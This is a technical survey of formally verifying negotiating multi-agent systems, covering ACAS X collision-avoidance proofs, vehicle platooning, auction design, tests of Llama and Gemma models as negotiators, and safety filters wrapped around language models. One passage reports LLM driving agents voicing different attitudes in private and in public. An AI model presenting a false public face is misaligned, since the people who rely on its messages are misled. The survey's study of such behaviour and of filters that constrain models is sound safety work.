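Sometimes verifying a small system is enough to prove that a property holds for all larger ones. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) studied identical robots that move along separate tracks and must stop in a target zone. They wanted to prove that whenever a robot stops, it knows every other robot is in the zone. The model has 201 states with 2 robots, about 10²⁷ with 30, and about 10⁵⁷ with 60. Their model checker took more than 14 minutes with 60 robots and could not finish building the model for 90 within an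 hour.

They proved that for systems of this type, it is enough to check as many robots as the property mentions. This property compares two robots, so checking two proves it for any number. The check took less than a tenth of a second.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio suggest that negotiations and auctions are good candidates for this method. But in their systems, all the agents are copies of one template, and each action involves either a single agent or all of them at once. A negotiation in which a drone asks one particular helicopter for a slot meets neither condition.

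Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that verifying a system for any number of parties is undecidable in general, so no method can work for every system. According to *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026), even simple properties are often undecidable when the agents have identities, as aircraft do.

How the parties communicate can determine whether a program can check that a negotiation can finish. *Wait-Only Broadcast Protocols are Easier to Verify* (Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, 2025) studies whether some number of identical agents, without identities, can all reach a chosen state together. A program can answer this in polynomial time if the agents communicate in pairs, but the question is undecidable if they broadcast to everyone. It becomes decidable again if no agent can be in a state where it could either send or receive, although the worst-case running time grows vastly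 faster than an exponential.

*Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) examines whether all groups above a certain size can finish when their agents communicate in pairs. The easy case has no leader, meaning an agent with a special role, but the rescue coordinator is a leader. Both studies also examine only whether the agents can finish in at least one run, whereas soundness requires that they can still finish whatever has happened so far.

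Designers can avoid the general problem by limiting how many parties may join one negotiation. If the limit is three, they can check every permitted combination of roles for two and three parties, and program the system to turn away a fourth. The fourth aircraft then has to wait outside the corridor until the others have finished, even if it would have had time to cross.

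## Proving that agreed manoeuvres are physically safe

Suppose the survey drone and the helicopter agree that the drone will pass underneath. Every message arrives, both sides record the same terms, and the negotiation finishes properly. They can still collide if the drone needs eight seconds to descend far enough and the helicopter arrives in six. To rule this out, a proof must cover speeds, accelerations and distances as well as messages.

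Researchers base these proofs on hybrid systems, which are models that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Accepting a proposal changes the drone's plan instantly, but the drone's height then changes gradually, following a differential equation. A typical model is a loop in which the software chooses an instruction that passes a safety test, the pilot or autopilot chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move for some length of time. The proof must cover every permitted choice and every length of time. There are infinitely many, so researchers write a mathematical argument and have a program called a theorem prover check each step.

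### Safe regions in ACAS X

ACAS X, the collision avoidance system in which stress testing found near-collisions, gives pilots instructions, called advisories, that set an upper or lower limit on the climb rate. For example, "Do not climb" sets an upper limit of zero, and "Climb 1,500" sets a lower limit of 1,500 feet per minute. Advisories never include turns. The designers assume that a pilot starts to comply within five seconds and changes the climb rate with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity (g/4). When an advisory strengthens an earlier one, they assume the pilot responds within three seconds and with at least g/3.

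The system chooses advisories from a table of scores, which a computer optimised to prevent collisions without alerting pilots too often. The table is too large to verify directly with a theorem prover, so *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) instead defines a safe region for each advisory. This is the set of relative positions and speeds from which an aircraft that follows the advisory cannot have a near-collision with the other aircraft (the intruder). A near-collision again means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

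The minimum a pilot can do to comply with "Climb 1,500" is accelerate upwards at exactly g/4 until the climb rate reaches 1,500 feet per minute, and then hold that rate. Every other way of complying keeps the aircraft on or above this minimum path. The intruder is therefore in the safe region if, at every future moment, it will be either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below the minimum path.

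The proof then works by induction:

1. At the start, the intruder is in the safe region for the current advisory.
2. The system may switch to a new advisory only if the intruder is in the safe region for that one too.
3. While the pilot complies, the aircraft stays on or above the minimum path, so the intruder stays in the region.
4. No point in the region is a near-collision, so none ever happens.

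The theorem prover KeYmaera confirmed the argument for all speeds, distances and accelerations that meet a few basic conditions, so engineers can reuse it when those values change. The proof gives no guarantee if the encounter starts outside the region. For example, two aircraft flying straight towards each other at the same height may already be too close for any advisory to help.

### A separation inequality with numbers

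Suppose both aircraft are flying level and head-on when one receives "Climb 1,500", and its pilot responds at once. For all but the closest encounters, the intruder is in the safe region if

25 × (*r* − 500) / *s* − 39 > *h* + 100

Here *r* is the horizontal distance in feet, *s* is the closing speed in feet per second, and *h* is the intruder's height above the climbing aircraft. The fraction is the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. The 39 feet is the height lost because the aircraft takes about three seconds to reach that climb rate.

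If the aircraft are at the same height and closing at 800 feet per second (about 470 knots), the horizontal gap *r* must be more than about 4,950 feet for the advisory to guarantee that they avoid a near-collision. From 4,000 feet, the climbing aircraft would have climbed only about 70 feet by the time the gap shrank to 500 feet. A pilot who climbed harder might still avoid the near-collision.

If the pilot flies level for three seconds before responding, the aircraft need another 2,400 feet, or 7,350 feet in total. But the pilot might not fly level during those seconds, so Jeannin and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which the aircraft accelerates the wrong way at g/3. The same calculation then gives about 14,150 feet, nearly three times the distance for an immediate response.

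### When the intruder makes its own decisions

In those proofs, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaced the hybrid system with a hybrid game, in which two players make independent decisions. The pilot chooses an acceleration first. The intruder then chooses its own, and can change it any number of times before the pilot chooses again. The pilot wins if there is never a near-collision. To prove safety, the researchers had to find a winning strategy, a rule for the pilot's choices that works against everything the intruder is allowed to do.

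When the intruder can climb or descend, the pilot must accelerate harder. If the intruder's vertical acceleration is always below some limit *c*, the pilot accelerates at g/4 + *c*, so the aircraft separate with a relative acceleration of at least g/4 whatever the intruder does. The safe region can therefore stay the same, provided that it is defined using the climb rate relative to the intruder. With a limit of g/8, for example, the guarantee holds only if the pilot's aircraft can accelerate at 3g/8.

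Another theorem covers an intruder that can vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum but cannot turn back. The position must then be safe for every closing speed in that range. No theorem in the paper covers an intruder that changes both its vertical speed and its closing speed.

Some of the games also allow a simple negotiation. Before accelerating, the pilot estimates how sharply the intruder will climb or descend. The pilot can assume the worst, which needs no communication, agree on a limit with the intruder, or announce one. If the intruder promises to hold its vertical speed, the pilot needs to accelerate at only g/4 instead of 3g/8. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the worst-case strategy is safe whether the intruder cooperates or interferes. A pilot who relied on an agreed limit would have to notice quickly if the intruder broke it, but ACAS X tracks other aircraft's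 positions and velocities, not their accelerations.

Jeannin and colleagues' earlier proofs showed that every way of following a safe advisory avoids a near-collision, but the game proofs show only that the pilot always has at least one safe choice. For example, if the intruder starts climbing after the pilot receives "Climb 1,500", a pilot who climbs at exactly 1,500 feet per minute may not be safe.

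The winning strategy can also exceed what a real aircraft can do. In the first game with a climbing intruder, the pilot reaches the required relative climb rate and then keeps accelerating at *c*, in case the intruder does too. The model limits acceleration but not climb rate. With *c* at g/8, ten seconds of acceleration adds about 2,400 feet per minute to the climb rate, and the aircraft would soon reach its maximum. The games also leave out the pilot's reaction time.

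### Comparing the proofs with the real tables

A safe region describes a good advisory, but the proof does not show that ACAS X issues such advisories. Jeannin and colleagues therefore checked the advisory at each of the 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories in run 13, a development version of the system. They counted a combination as a counterexample when the system's advisory failed the safety condition but a different advisory would have met it.

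With a three-second pilot delay, about 15.2 billion combinations, or 2.3% of the total, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% included positions from which no advisory met the condition, so not all of them were safe.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. With no advisory, the climbing aircraft would be about 1,000 feet above the intruder when they passed. Instead it receives "Do not climb" and levels off after gaining about 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending, and they pass only 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, so the developers began improving that part of the system.

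Many of the other counterexamples were less serious. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it later, but the first comparison required each advisory to be safe forever. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, added a looser condition called "safeable". An advisory is safeable if it is safe for the next few seconds and a later advisory can then keep the aircraft safe. The table shows their results for a pilot who takes three seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to g/3 in the meantime.

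| | Each advisory must be safe forever | Later corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations checked | About 196 billion | About 648 billion |
| Counterexamples | 14.95 billion | 278 million |
| No advisory meets the condition | 11.59 billion | 12.30 billion |

The stricter check covered only combinations in which the system had not yet issued an advisory. Its counterexamples make up about 7.6% of those, so the earlier figure of 2.3% depends heavily on which other combinations are included. The share falls to about 0.04% when later corrections are allowed. These percentages are not failure rates, because the table weights rare and common encounters equally. The safety conditions are also stricter than necessary in places, so some counterexamples are harmless.

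Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. In flight, the system estimates scores for positions between the table's entries, and the best advisory there can differ from the advisory at every neighbouring entry. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes to coordinate with other equipped aircraft, so it could not have found the three-aircraft failure that stress testing revealed.

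### Refining the proofs

The original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, a 2022 paper that describes a way to derive the boundary of a safe region automatically. This was partly because the proof needed two versions of each region. One version refers to every future moment, which makes it easy to reason about but slow to compute. The other is a set of inequalities like the one above, which a computer can check quickly. Even after proving the two equivalent, the researchers needed more than 200 proof steps to transfer the safety result from the first to the second.

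In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) reduced this to 16 steps. Their method uses refinement. System A refines system B if B can do everything A can do, so any safety property of B also holds for A. An engineer who changes one part of a model then has to prove only that the new part refines the old one within that model. They applied the method to the simplest ACAS X model, in which the pilot responds immediately and the intruder flies straight.

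Prebet and Platzer also dealt with the assumption in many hybrid proofs that the controller reacts the instant something happens. Real software checks its sensors at intervals. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so a controller that reacts instantly can wait until an obstacle is 40 metres away. If the controller checks only every tenth of a second, and the car may be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared between checks, it needs about 42.8 metres. Prebet and Platzer transferred the safety proof from the instant controller to the one that checks at intervals. Most of the ACAS X games with later corrections or time limits still rely on instant detection, so an engineer would have to work out a similar margin for them.

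Other researchers are extending the tools. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) covers games with three players, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to write the proofs.

### Joining and leaving a platoon

In a vehicle platoon, a driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically at short distances. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verified how vehicles join and leave. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request, and the leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the gap is ready, the leader sends its agreement and the joining driver changes lane by hand. Automatic speed control then brings the vehicle closer to the one in front, automatic steering takes over, and the gap behind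 closes to about 5 metres.

An agent program makes each vehicle's decisions, choosing actions according to explicit beliefs and goals. The researchers checked this program with AJPF, a model checker that runs the actual code with every combination of incoming messages and sensor reports. They proved, for example, that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. The checks took around 12 hours. AJPF cannot handle deadlines and is far too slow for a whole platoon.

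Timing was checked on a simpler model of a leader and three vehicles, built by hand in Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. Uppaal took less than three seconds to confirm that a completed join takes 50 to 90 seconds and a completed departure takes 30 to 50 seconds.

Each tool therefore saw only part of the system, and the researchers had to prove that the two results could be combined:

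- For AJPF, they removed the deadlines from each vehicle's surroundings. A message that must really arrive within three seconds could now arrive at any time. These surroundings allow everything that the real ones do and more, so a decision that is always correct in them is also correct in the real ones.
- For Uppaal, they replaced each agent program with a simple automaton that exchanges the same messages but leaves out the reasoning.

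Their theorem states that if both checks succeed, the complete system has both sets of properties. It assumes that the agent programs have no timing of their own, because they make decisions almost instantly. If a vehicle's computer took ten seconds to choose a plan, both checks would still succeed, but joining could take longer than 90 seconds. The two kinds of requirement must also stay separate, so the theorem does not cover a rule such as "the vehicle must believe within five seconds that the leader has agreed".

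The published timing figures are not quite consistent. The paper gives 5 to 15 seconds for changing the spacing, 15 to 25 for changing lane and 5 to 15 for closing up. A join includes two changes of spacing, so it should take 30 to 70 seconds, and leaving should take 20 to 40. The verified limits would be right if changing the spacing took 15 to 25 seconds, so one of the printed figures is probably an error. An engineer relying on the 90-second limit would need to find out which times the model used.

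The proof about lane changes concerns what the vehicle believes. If a faulty message makes it believe that the leader has agreed, it can move into a gap that does not exist and still satisfy the proven property. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defends this choice, arguing that no proof can guarantee what happens in the real world without assumptions about it, and that a complicated model makes those assumptions hard to see. The paper's method proves that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, and leaves the effects of its actions to a separate analysis.

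Kamali and colleagues also left out the platoon's procedures for slow or failed communication. Adding them made the program too large for AJPF to verify any property. The proof therefore covers vehicles joining and leaving when communication works, but not the safe default for when it doesn't.

Later work covers part of the physical side. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds the road space that each vehicle claims and needs to operate safely. In *Safety Certified Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under Unreliable Inter-vehicle Communications* (2016), da Silva and Lin proved that a following vehicle can avoid hitting the one in front even when messages about its speed arrive late or not at all. They assume a known maximum delay and known limits on how hard each vehicle can brake.

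At platoon distances, a difference in braking limits can cause a collision. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the lead vehicle can brake at 8 metres per second squared but the follower only at 6. The lead vehicle needs about 56 metres to stop and the follower about 75, so the follower needs a gap of about 19 metres even if it reacts instantly. With a 5-metre gap, it would hit the lead vehicle in an emergency stop, even if both had followed the joining procedure perfectly.

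### What the proofs leave open

The ACAS X proofs assume that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly. In the head-on example, if the intruder is really 50 feet higher than the sensors report, the aircraft need about 6,550 feet instead of 4,950. Engineers can allow for this by adding the largest expected error to the required separation, but the proof then holds only if the error never exceeds that amount.

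The models that include a pilot delay cover any delay up to a chosen limit. If that limit is three seconds and the pilot takes four, the aircraft may already have left the safe region. The proof also does not cover a pilot who disregards the advisory.

As with the intersection protocol, the real software may differ from the model in the proof. AJPF narrows this gap by checking the actual agent program, but the platoon's timing model was still written separately by hand. Even copying a formula can introduce an error. The 2016 ACAS X paper's formula for an aircraft's height after the first few seconds of an advisory uses the target climb rate where it should use the current one. For an aircraft that starts level and receives "Climb 1,500", the formula gives a climb of 29 feet in the first second instead of the correct 4 feet. The 2021 paper has the correct version. The mistake may be only in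 the 2016 paper's text, but anyone who programmed a safety check from it would copy the mistake into the software.

The proof holds only if the other parties also stay within the model's assumptions. The ACAS X game proofs don't cover an intruder that climbs harder than the limit, turns back or brings a third aircraft with it. In the rescue mission, the helicopter crew could include their maximum climb and descent accelerations in the agreement, so that the drone's proof uses real figures. Monitoring software could then warn the drone if the helicopter exceeded those limits, but the drone would still need enough distance to act.

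## Self-interested negotiators and language models

Suppose the survey drone and the second operator's drone both need to cross the corridor at 10:00. If one company owned both, its engineers could program each drone to report how urgently it needs the slot, and the more urgent one would go first. But if the second operator's contract pays by the area searched, that operator gains by calling every crossing urgent. The survey drone's owner cannot check these claims, because only the second operator has the information that determines urgency. The less urgent drone could therefore go first even though both drones followed the protocol, agreed in time and flew safely.

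Economists call a set of rules for self-interested parties a mechanism. Mechanism design is the study of which rules give good results when each party does whatever is best for itself.

### Three properties of a mechanism

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses the field's standard definitions, in which each party places a value on every possible outcome, including no deal.

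- A mechanism is efficient if no other outcome would have a higher total value for the parties. An outcome's efficiency is its total value divided by the highest possible total.
- It is individually rational if no party ends up worse off than with no deal.
- It is truthful, or strategy-proof, if a party can never do better by misreporting its values, whatever the others do.

Suppose two operators have to divide 100 minutes of corridor time and 100 minutes on a landing pad. The first values a corridor minute at 2 and a pad minute at 1, and the second values a corridor minute at 1 and a pad minute at 2. If they split both equally, each gets 150, for a total of 300. If the first takes all the corridor time and the second all the pad time, each gets 200, for a total of 400. Both operators would prefer this second deal to the equal split, which looks fair but is only 75% efficient.

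### An auction for a landing slot

Suppose three operators want the same landing slot, which is worth €40 to the first, €65 to the second and €90 to the third. In a second-price auction, each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, the third operator wins, pays €65 and gains €25.

No operator can do better than bidding truthfully. Let *v* be what the slot is worth to an operator, and *h* the highest bid from anyone else. If the operator wins, it pays *h* and gains *v* − *h*, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Winning benefits the operator when *h* is below *v* and hurts it when *h* is above *v*, and a bid of *v* wins in the first case and loses in the second.

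Bidding below *v* changes the result only when *h* lies between the bid and *v*, in which case the operator misses a profitable slot. The €90 operator would still win and pay €65 if it bid €70, but would get nothing if it bid €60. Bidding above *v* changes the result only when *h* lies between *v* and the bid, in which case the operator overpays. If the €65 operator bid €100, it would win, pay €90 and lose €25.

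The auction is therefore truthful. It is also efficient, because the slot goes to the operator that values it most, and individually rational, because a truthful bidder never pays more than the slot is worth to it. If winners paid their own bids, the €90 operator would want to bid just over €65 and would have to guess the others' bids. A second-price auction removes the need to guess, so a tester can check each operator's bidding software separately by giving it a value and seeing whether it bids that value.

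The guarantee covers one bidder misreporting alone. If the second and third operators agree that the second will stay out, the price falls to €40. The auctioneer must also keep the bids secret and calculate the price honestly. Albayaydh and Zhao specify an auction format in which each bidder first sends a cryptographic commitment, so that nobody can change a bid later.

Few negotiations can guarantee that no party gains by misreporting its preferences. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more outcomes are possible and the parties may rank them in any order, the only rule with this guarantee is one that always follows the same party's wishes. An auction can avoid this because it involves payments and assumes that bidders care only about whether they win and what they pay. Bids also reflect what an operator can afford, which may have little to do with need. A delivery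 company could outbid the operator of a rescue helicopter carrying a casualty, so mission planners would have to give the helicopter priority before any auction began.

### What a group of parties can force

Engineers may not know what the other parties want. They can still ask what those parties could bring about at worst. Alternating-time temporal logic, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in a 2002 paper, is a language for such questions. In its models, every party chooses a move in each state, and the combination of moves determines the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the group A has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. With ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "always", an engineer could write these requirements for the rescue mission:

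- ⟨⟨coordinator⟩⟩ □ ¬crossing: the coordinator alone can keep the drone out of the corridor.
- ⟨⟨drone, helicopter⟩⟩ ◇ finished: the drone and the helicopter can bring the negotiation to an end without anyone else's help.
- ¬⟨⟨drone, other drone⟩⟩ ◇ unapproved crossing: the two drones cannot obtain an unapproved crossing even if they work together.

Soundness is weaker than the second requirement because it means only that the negotiation can still finish, and finishing may depend on a party that would rather stall.

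Hoffmann (2014) studied whether a group in a negotiation diagram can force the negotiation to end, and whether it can force a particular result. Either the group or its opponents choose the result of each step in the diagram. In Hoffmann's example, two sisters want an answer about a party, and the majority decides at each step. If they go to each parent together, they outnumber that parent and can force a yes or a no. If one goes alone, the parents can send her back and forth forever.

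Answering either question takes exponential time in the worst case. This remains true if the diagram is deterministic but may be unsound, or sound but not deterministic. If it is both, the time is at most roughly proportional to the number of results multiplied by the number of parties. The method works backwards from the end:

1. Start a list that contains only End.
2. Add any step the group owns if at least one of its results sends all its parties to steps on the list.
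3. Add any step the opponents own if every one of its results does so.
4. Repeat until the list stops growing. The group can force the negotiation to end exactly when Start is on the list.

In the version of the corridor diagram in which the helicopter attends Clearance, the drone and the coordinator can force an end only by giving up the crossing. This holds if the coordinator chooses the result of Clearance and the helicopter chooses that of Slot, where it may grant, refuse or make a counter-proposal that leads back to Slot. Release joins the list of points from which the drone and the coordinator can force an end because it leads only to End. Slot does not join, because the helicopter could make counter-proposals forever. Clearance joins because the coordinator can veto, and Start therefore joins too.

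The drone cannot ensure on its own that the negotiation ends, because the helicopter might stall after the coordinator approves. A fixed limit on counter-proposals ensures that the negotiation ends whatever anyone chooses.

Hoffmann also proved that in sound deterministic diagrams the group's winning choice at each step depends only on that step. This helps over a radio link because a party does not need to know what is happening elsewhere in the negotiation.

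### Testing the theory on language models

The auction proof shows how a bidder should bid, but a language model produces its bid by continuing a text and may bid differently. In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao tested two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. Both were small and well behind the leading models of the time.

In the first task, two copies of the same model divided two goods. Their preferences were opposite, like those of the operators sharing the corridor and the pad. Some pairs chatted without a protocol. Others had to use a protocol with fixed message types for offers, acceptances and refusals, either with or without software that checked each message. Each model had 30 trials per condition.

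| Model | Condition | Agreement | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol with checking | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
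| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol with checking | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

With the protocol, the models agreed in all 30 trials. Without it, Llama 3.1 apparently failed to agree in three trials, but when Albayaydh and Zhao read those conversations, they found that the models had reached a deal in two of them and the scoring program had missed it because of the wording. In the third, a model accepted its own counter-proposal. The true agreement rate without the protocol was therefore about 97%, one trial short of perfect, so the protocol improved agreement less than the original scores suggest. By the rule of three, 30 agreements in 30 trials are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

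The protocol had less effect on the quality of the deals. Llama 3.1's deals were about as efficient as an equal split of everything would have been in the corridor example, while Llama 4 Scout's deals improved by about seven points.

In the second task, three copies of a model, assigned values of 40, 65 and 90, bid in a second-price auction. The bidder with the highest value won every time. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1's ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 in only one of 30.

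These wrong bids probably cost nothing, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price if the others bid truthfully. But against different rivals, a bid of 75 would have lost to one of 80, and a bid of 100 would have beaten one of 95 at a loss of 5. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that anyone who checked only who won would have seen no difference between the two models. An operator that replaced one model with the other could change how its drone bids without any visible change in the protocol.

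Llama 4 Scout's perfect record does not show that it understood the auction either, because a model that only repeated the value in its instructions would get the same score. Running the same test with winners paying their own bids, which makes truthful bidding a mistake, would help separate the two explanations.

The third task most resembled dividing work in a mission. Three agents with private costs had six rounds to agree on who would do which of five tasks, and all three had to accept exactly the same assignment. They succeeded in one of 24 trials (4.2%), and that assignment was only 52.2% efficient. The researchers had planned to compare three conditions, but a programming gap gave every condition the same strict instructions, and they ran out of computing quota before testing two of the conditions. They also kept no transcripts. The result is a reason for caution about three-party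 negotiations, but it does not show whether the model, the six-round limit or the required message format caused the failures.

### Checking messages before delivery

The checking software sits between the agents and compares each message with the protocol's rules, for example that turn numbers increase by one and that nobody changes the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the software returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is legal but odd, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the software delivers it with a flag. It also logs everything. To use it with a different protocol, engineers only have to supply new rules.

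Albayaydh and Zhao consider more consistent results the clearest benefit of checking. For Llama 3.1, checking cut the standard deviation of the deals' efficiency from 15.2 points to 8.3. For Llama 4 Scout, the drop was from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be chance with 30 trials in each group. Average efficiency hardly changed for either model. The researchers did not measure how much delay the checks add, which would matter for a drone that needs an answer within eight seconds.

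The software can reject an offer with an impossible turn number, but not a false claim of urgency in a correctly formatted message.

### From bargaining games to missions

These games can test whether a model follows a protocol, finds a deal that suits both sides and bids according to its interests. A model that fails in a quiet two-party game is unlikely to do better over a bad radio link. Success in the games is much weaker evidence that a model will negotiate well in a mission. Every division of the goods in the first task is permissible, and a poor one only lowers the score. In a mission, some agreements are forbidden even if both parties like them. For example, a drone must not trade away its battery reserve for an earlier slot. An average efficiency of 83% also does not show how often the worst deals occur.

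Training from human feedback tends to make language models agreeable. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that this could make the models concede too soon, but did not test the idea. Conceding too soon may be harmless in a game, but a survey drone with that tendency might accept a detour that it doesn't have enough charge to fly.

Behaviour can also depend heavily on the instructions. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) used one copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B to represent all the self-driving cars on a road and another to represent all the human-driven ones. Each copy claimed a share of the road, and they had five rounds to reach a deal, which required the claims to add up to no more than the whole. The study ran 1,080 trials in all. When the researchers gave both sides background facts about traffic and told them to bargain aggressively, they agreed in 31.85% of trials. When both were told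 to be fair, they agreed in 99.26%. The second operator could therefore greatly change its drone's behaviour by rewriting a few sentences that the tester never sees.

More agreement is not always safer. In trials where only the human-driven side had instructions to be fair, adding the background facts reduced agreement from 70.37% to 54.81%. Zhou and colleagues think agreement fell because that side then argued for larger safety gaps. A safety engineer would want it to do so if the gaps were necessary.

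*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that LLM-based driving agents can express different attitudes in private and in public, even when their private and public bids match. A friendly message is therefore not a reliable guide to an agent's private attitude.

### Cars that negotiate in plain language

Several research groups have put language models into simulated cars and let them talk. In September 2026, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMIN*, tested a system that starts a negotiation when it predicts that cars' plans will conflict. The cars take turns to propose several joint plans, such as one car stopping while another passes. An evaluator scores each plan as follows:

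score = 0.5 × safety + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.3 × consensus

The planned paths determine the scores for safety and efficiency (progress along the route), while a language model judges whether the cars are willing to follow the plan. The cars adopt a plan that scores at least 0.85. If no plan reaches that score within three rounds, they use the best one found.

The system reached consensus in 86.25% of negotiations, compared with 33.9% for a baseline. Negotiations took 9.5 seconds on average, enough time for a car moving at 15 metres per second to travel over 140 metres. A faster controller drives each car in the meantime, but the situation may have changed by the time the cars agree.

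The cars completed 81% of the driving tasks without a collision or other penalty. With pedestrians and cyclists present, this fell to 67%. In some failures, cars finished their routes but hit each other where their paths crossed, and in others they ran out of time.

The formula also lets the cars trade safety for efficiency and consensus. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a plan with perfect efficiency and consensus passes with a safety score of only 0.7. A mission constraint should instead reject an unsafe plan before any scoring. The published averages for the final plans were 0.928 for safety, 0.198 for efficiency and 0.851 for consensus, which gives a total of about 0.76. That total is below the threshold, so it is unclear how most negotiations could have met it, unless the averages come from a different set of negotiations.

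An earlier system shows that simple rules can provide much of the benefit of negotiating in language. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 92 tasks with two to eight cars. Cars that negotiated in language succeeded in 80% of the tasks, and cars that followed fixed rules based on traffic norms succeeded in 72%. Both methods succeeded in 72% of intersection tasks, and they were almost equal in merging. Most of the difference came from lane changes, where negotiation succeeded in 50% of tasks and the rules in 25%. Limiting each conversation to cars with conflicting paths mattered more than either method. When the researchers turned this feature off, the cars kept stopping and completed no task successfully.

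Exchanging messages can make autonomous cars perform worse. Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CoopReflect*, found that untrained cars leaving a highway succeeded in 66.1% of trials when silent, but only 46.7% when they could send messages. In merging, messages raised success from zero to 32.8%. After the cars had practised together and discussed their failures, they succeeded in 81% to 96% of trials across three negotiation scenarios.

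The trained cars settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go" while learning with one another, so the results do not show how well they would negotiate with another manufacturer's car. The large model also needed about ten seconds of computing for every half-second of driving. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model took 0.2 seconds or less in the negotiation scenarios and succeeded in 89% to 100% of trials.

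In all three of these driving studies, the cars were trying to help one another. None of the studies tested a car that lies to get through first.

### A certified filter around the model

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, recommends that the model work slowly, choosing goals and settings, while a fast controller with proven properties moves the machine. A safety filter sits between them and changes any command that would lead to an unsafe state.

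Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is zero or positive whenever the machine is safe. Suppose the survey drone must stay at least 150 metres from the helicopter, so *h* is the distance between them minus 150. The filter could limit the decrease in *h* to 10% of its current value per second. At 250 metres, *h* is 100 and the two aircraft may approach each other at up to 10 metres per second. At 170 metres the limit is 2, and at 150 it is zero. These limits maintain the separation however bad the language model's reasoning is. If the model commands 15 metres per second towards a hovering helicopter 250 metres away, the filter reduces the speed to 10.

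The filter still relies on assumptions about the other aircraft. If the helicopter flies towards the drone at 30 metres per second when the two are 250 metres apart, the drone has to retreat at 20 metres per second or more. If it cannot fly that fast, no command meets the condition. This simple version also assumes that the drone changes speed instantly, so a real filter must allow for acceleration.

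For groups of machines, Du and Chan find only one approach that offers a real safety guarantee today: the language model only proposes actions, and a filter is responsible for safety. Their examples include SwarmGPT, where a language model plans a drone display and an optimiser corrects the flight paths, and SkySim, where a separate filter keeps drones apart as they follow instructions in ordinary language.

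Language models now assign roles in robot teams and negotiate between vehicles, but Du and Chan found almost no proofs that groups coordinated this way will settle into stable behaviour. Such proofs are difficult because they usually require a general limit on a model's errors, which nobody can yet provide, and because errors spread when each machine acts on information from the others. Decisions that each make sense locally may also contradict one another.

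A filter on every machine does not solve this problem. If the two drones meet head-on outside the corridor, each filter can stop its own drone at a safe distance, but both may then hover and keep negotiating until one has to leave to protect its battery reserve.

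## Negotiating with humans

In the search-and-rescue mission, the coordinator could end the stand-off between two hovering drones by ordering one to leave. The mission's safety would then depend partly on the coordinator, so any proof about it would have to model their behaviour. Engineers cannot determine that behaviour from code, and the same coordinator may act differently at the end of a long shift.

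### Three ways to model a coordinator

The simplest way to model the coordinator is to let them approve, veto, revoke, repeat an order or say nothing in every state of the model, and have the model checker try every possibility. A property verified this way holds whether the coordinator is careful, confused or absent.

This model is good at finding timing problems. Suppose the drone flies at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop, which it covers in 2.5 seconds at full speed, so a veto that arrives less than 2.5 seconds before it would enter the corridor cannot keep it out. The checker tries a veto at every moment and would report that "no entry after a veto" is false. The designers would then have to reword the rule or make the drone slow down as it approaches the corridor.

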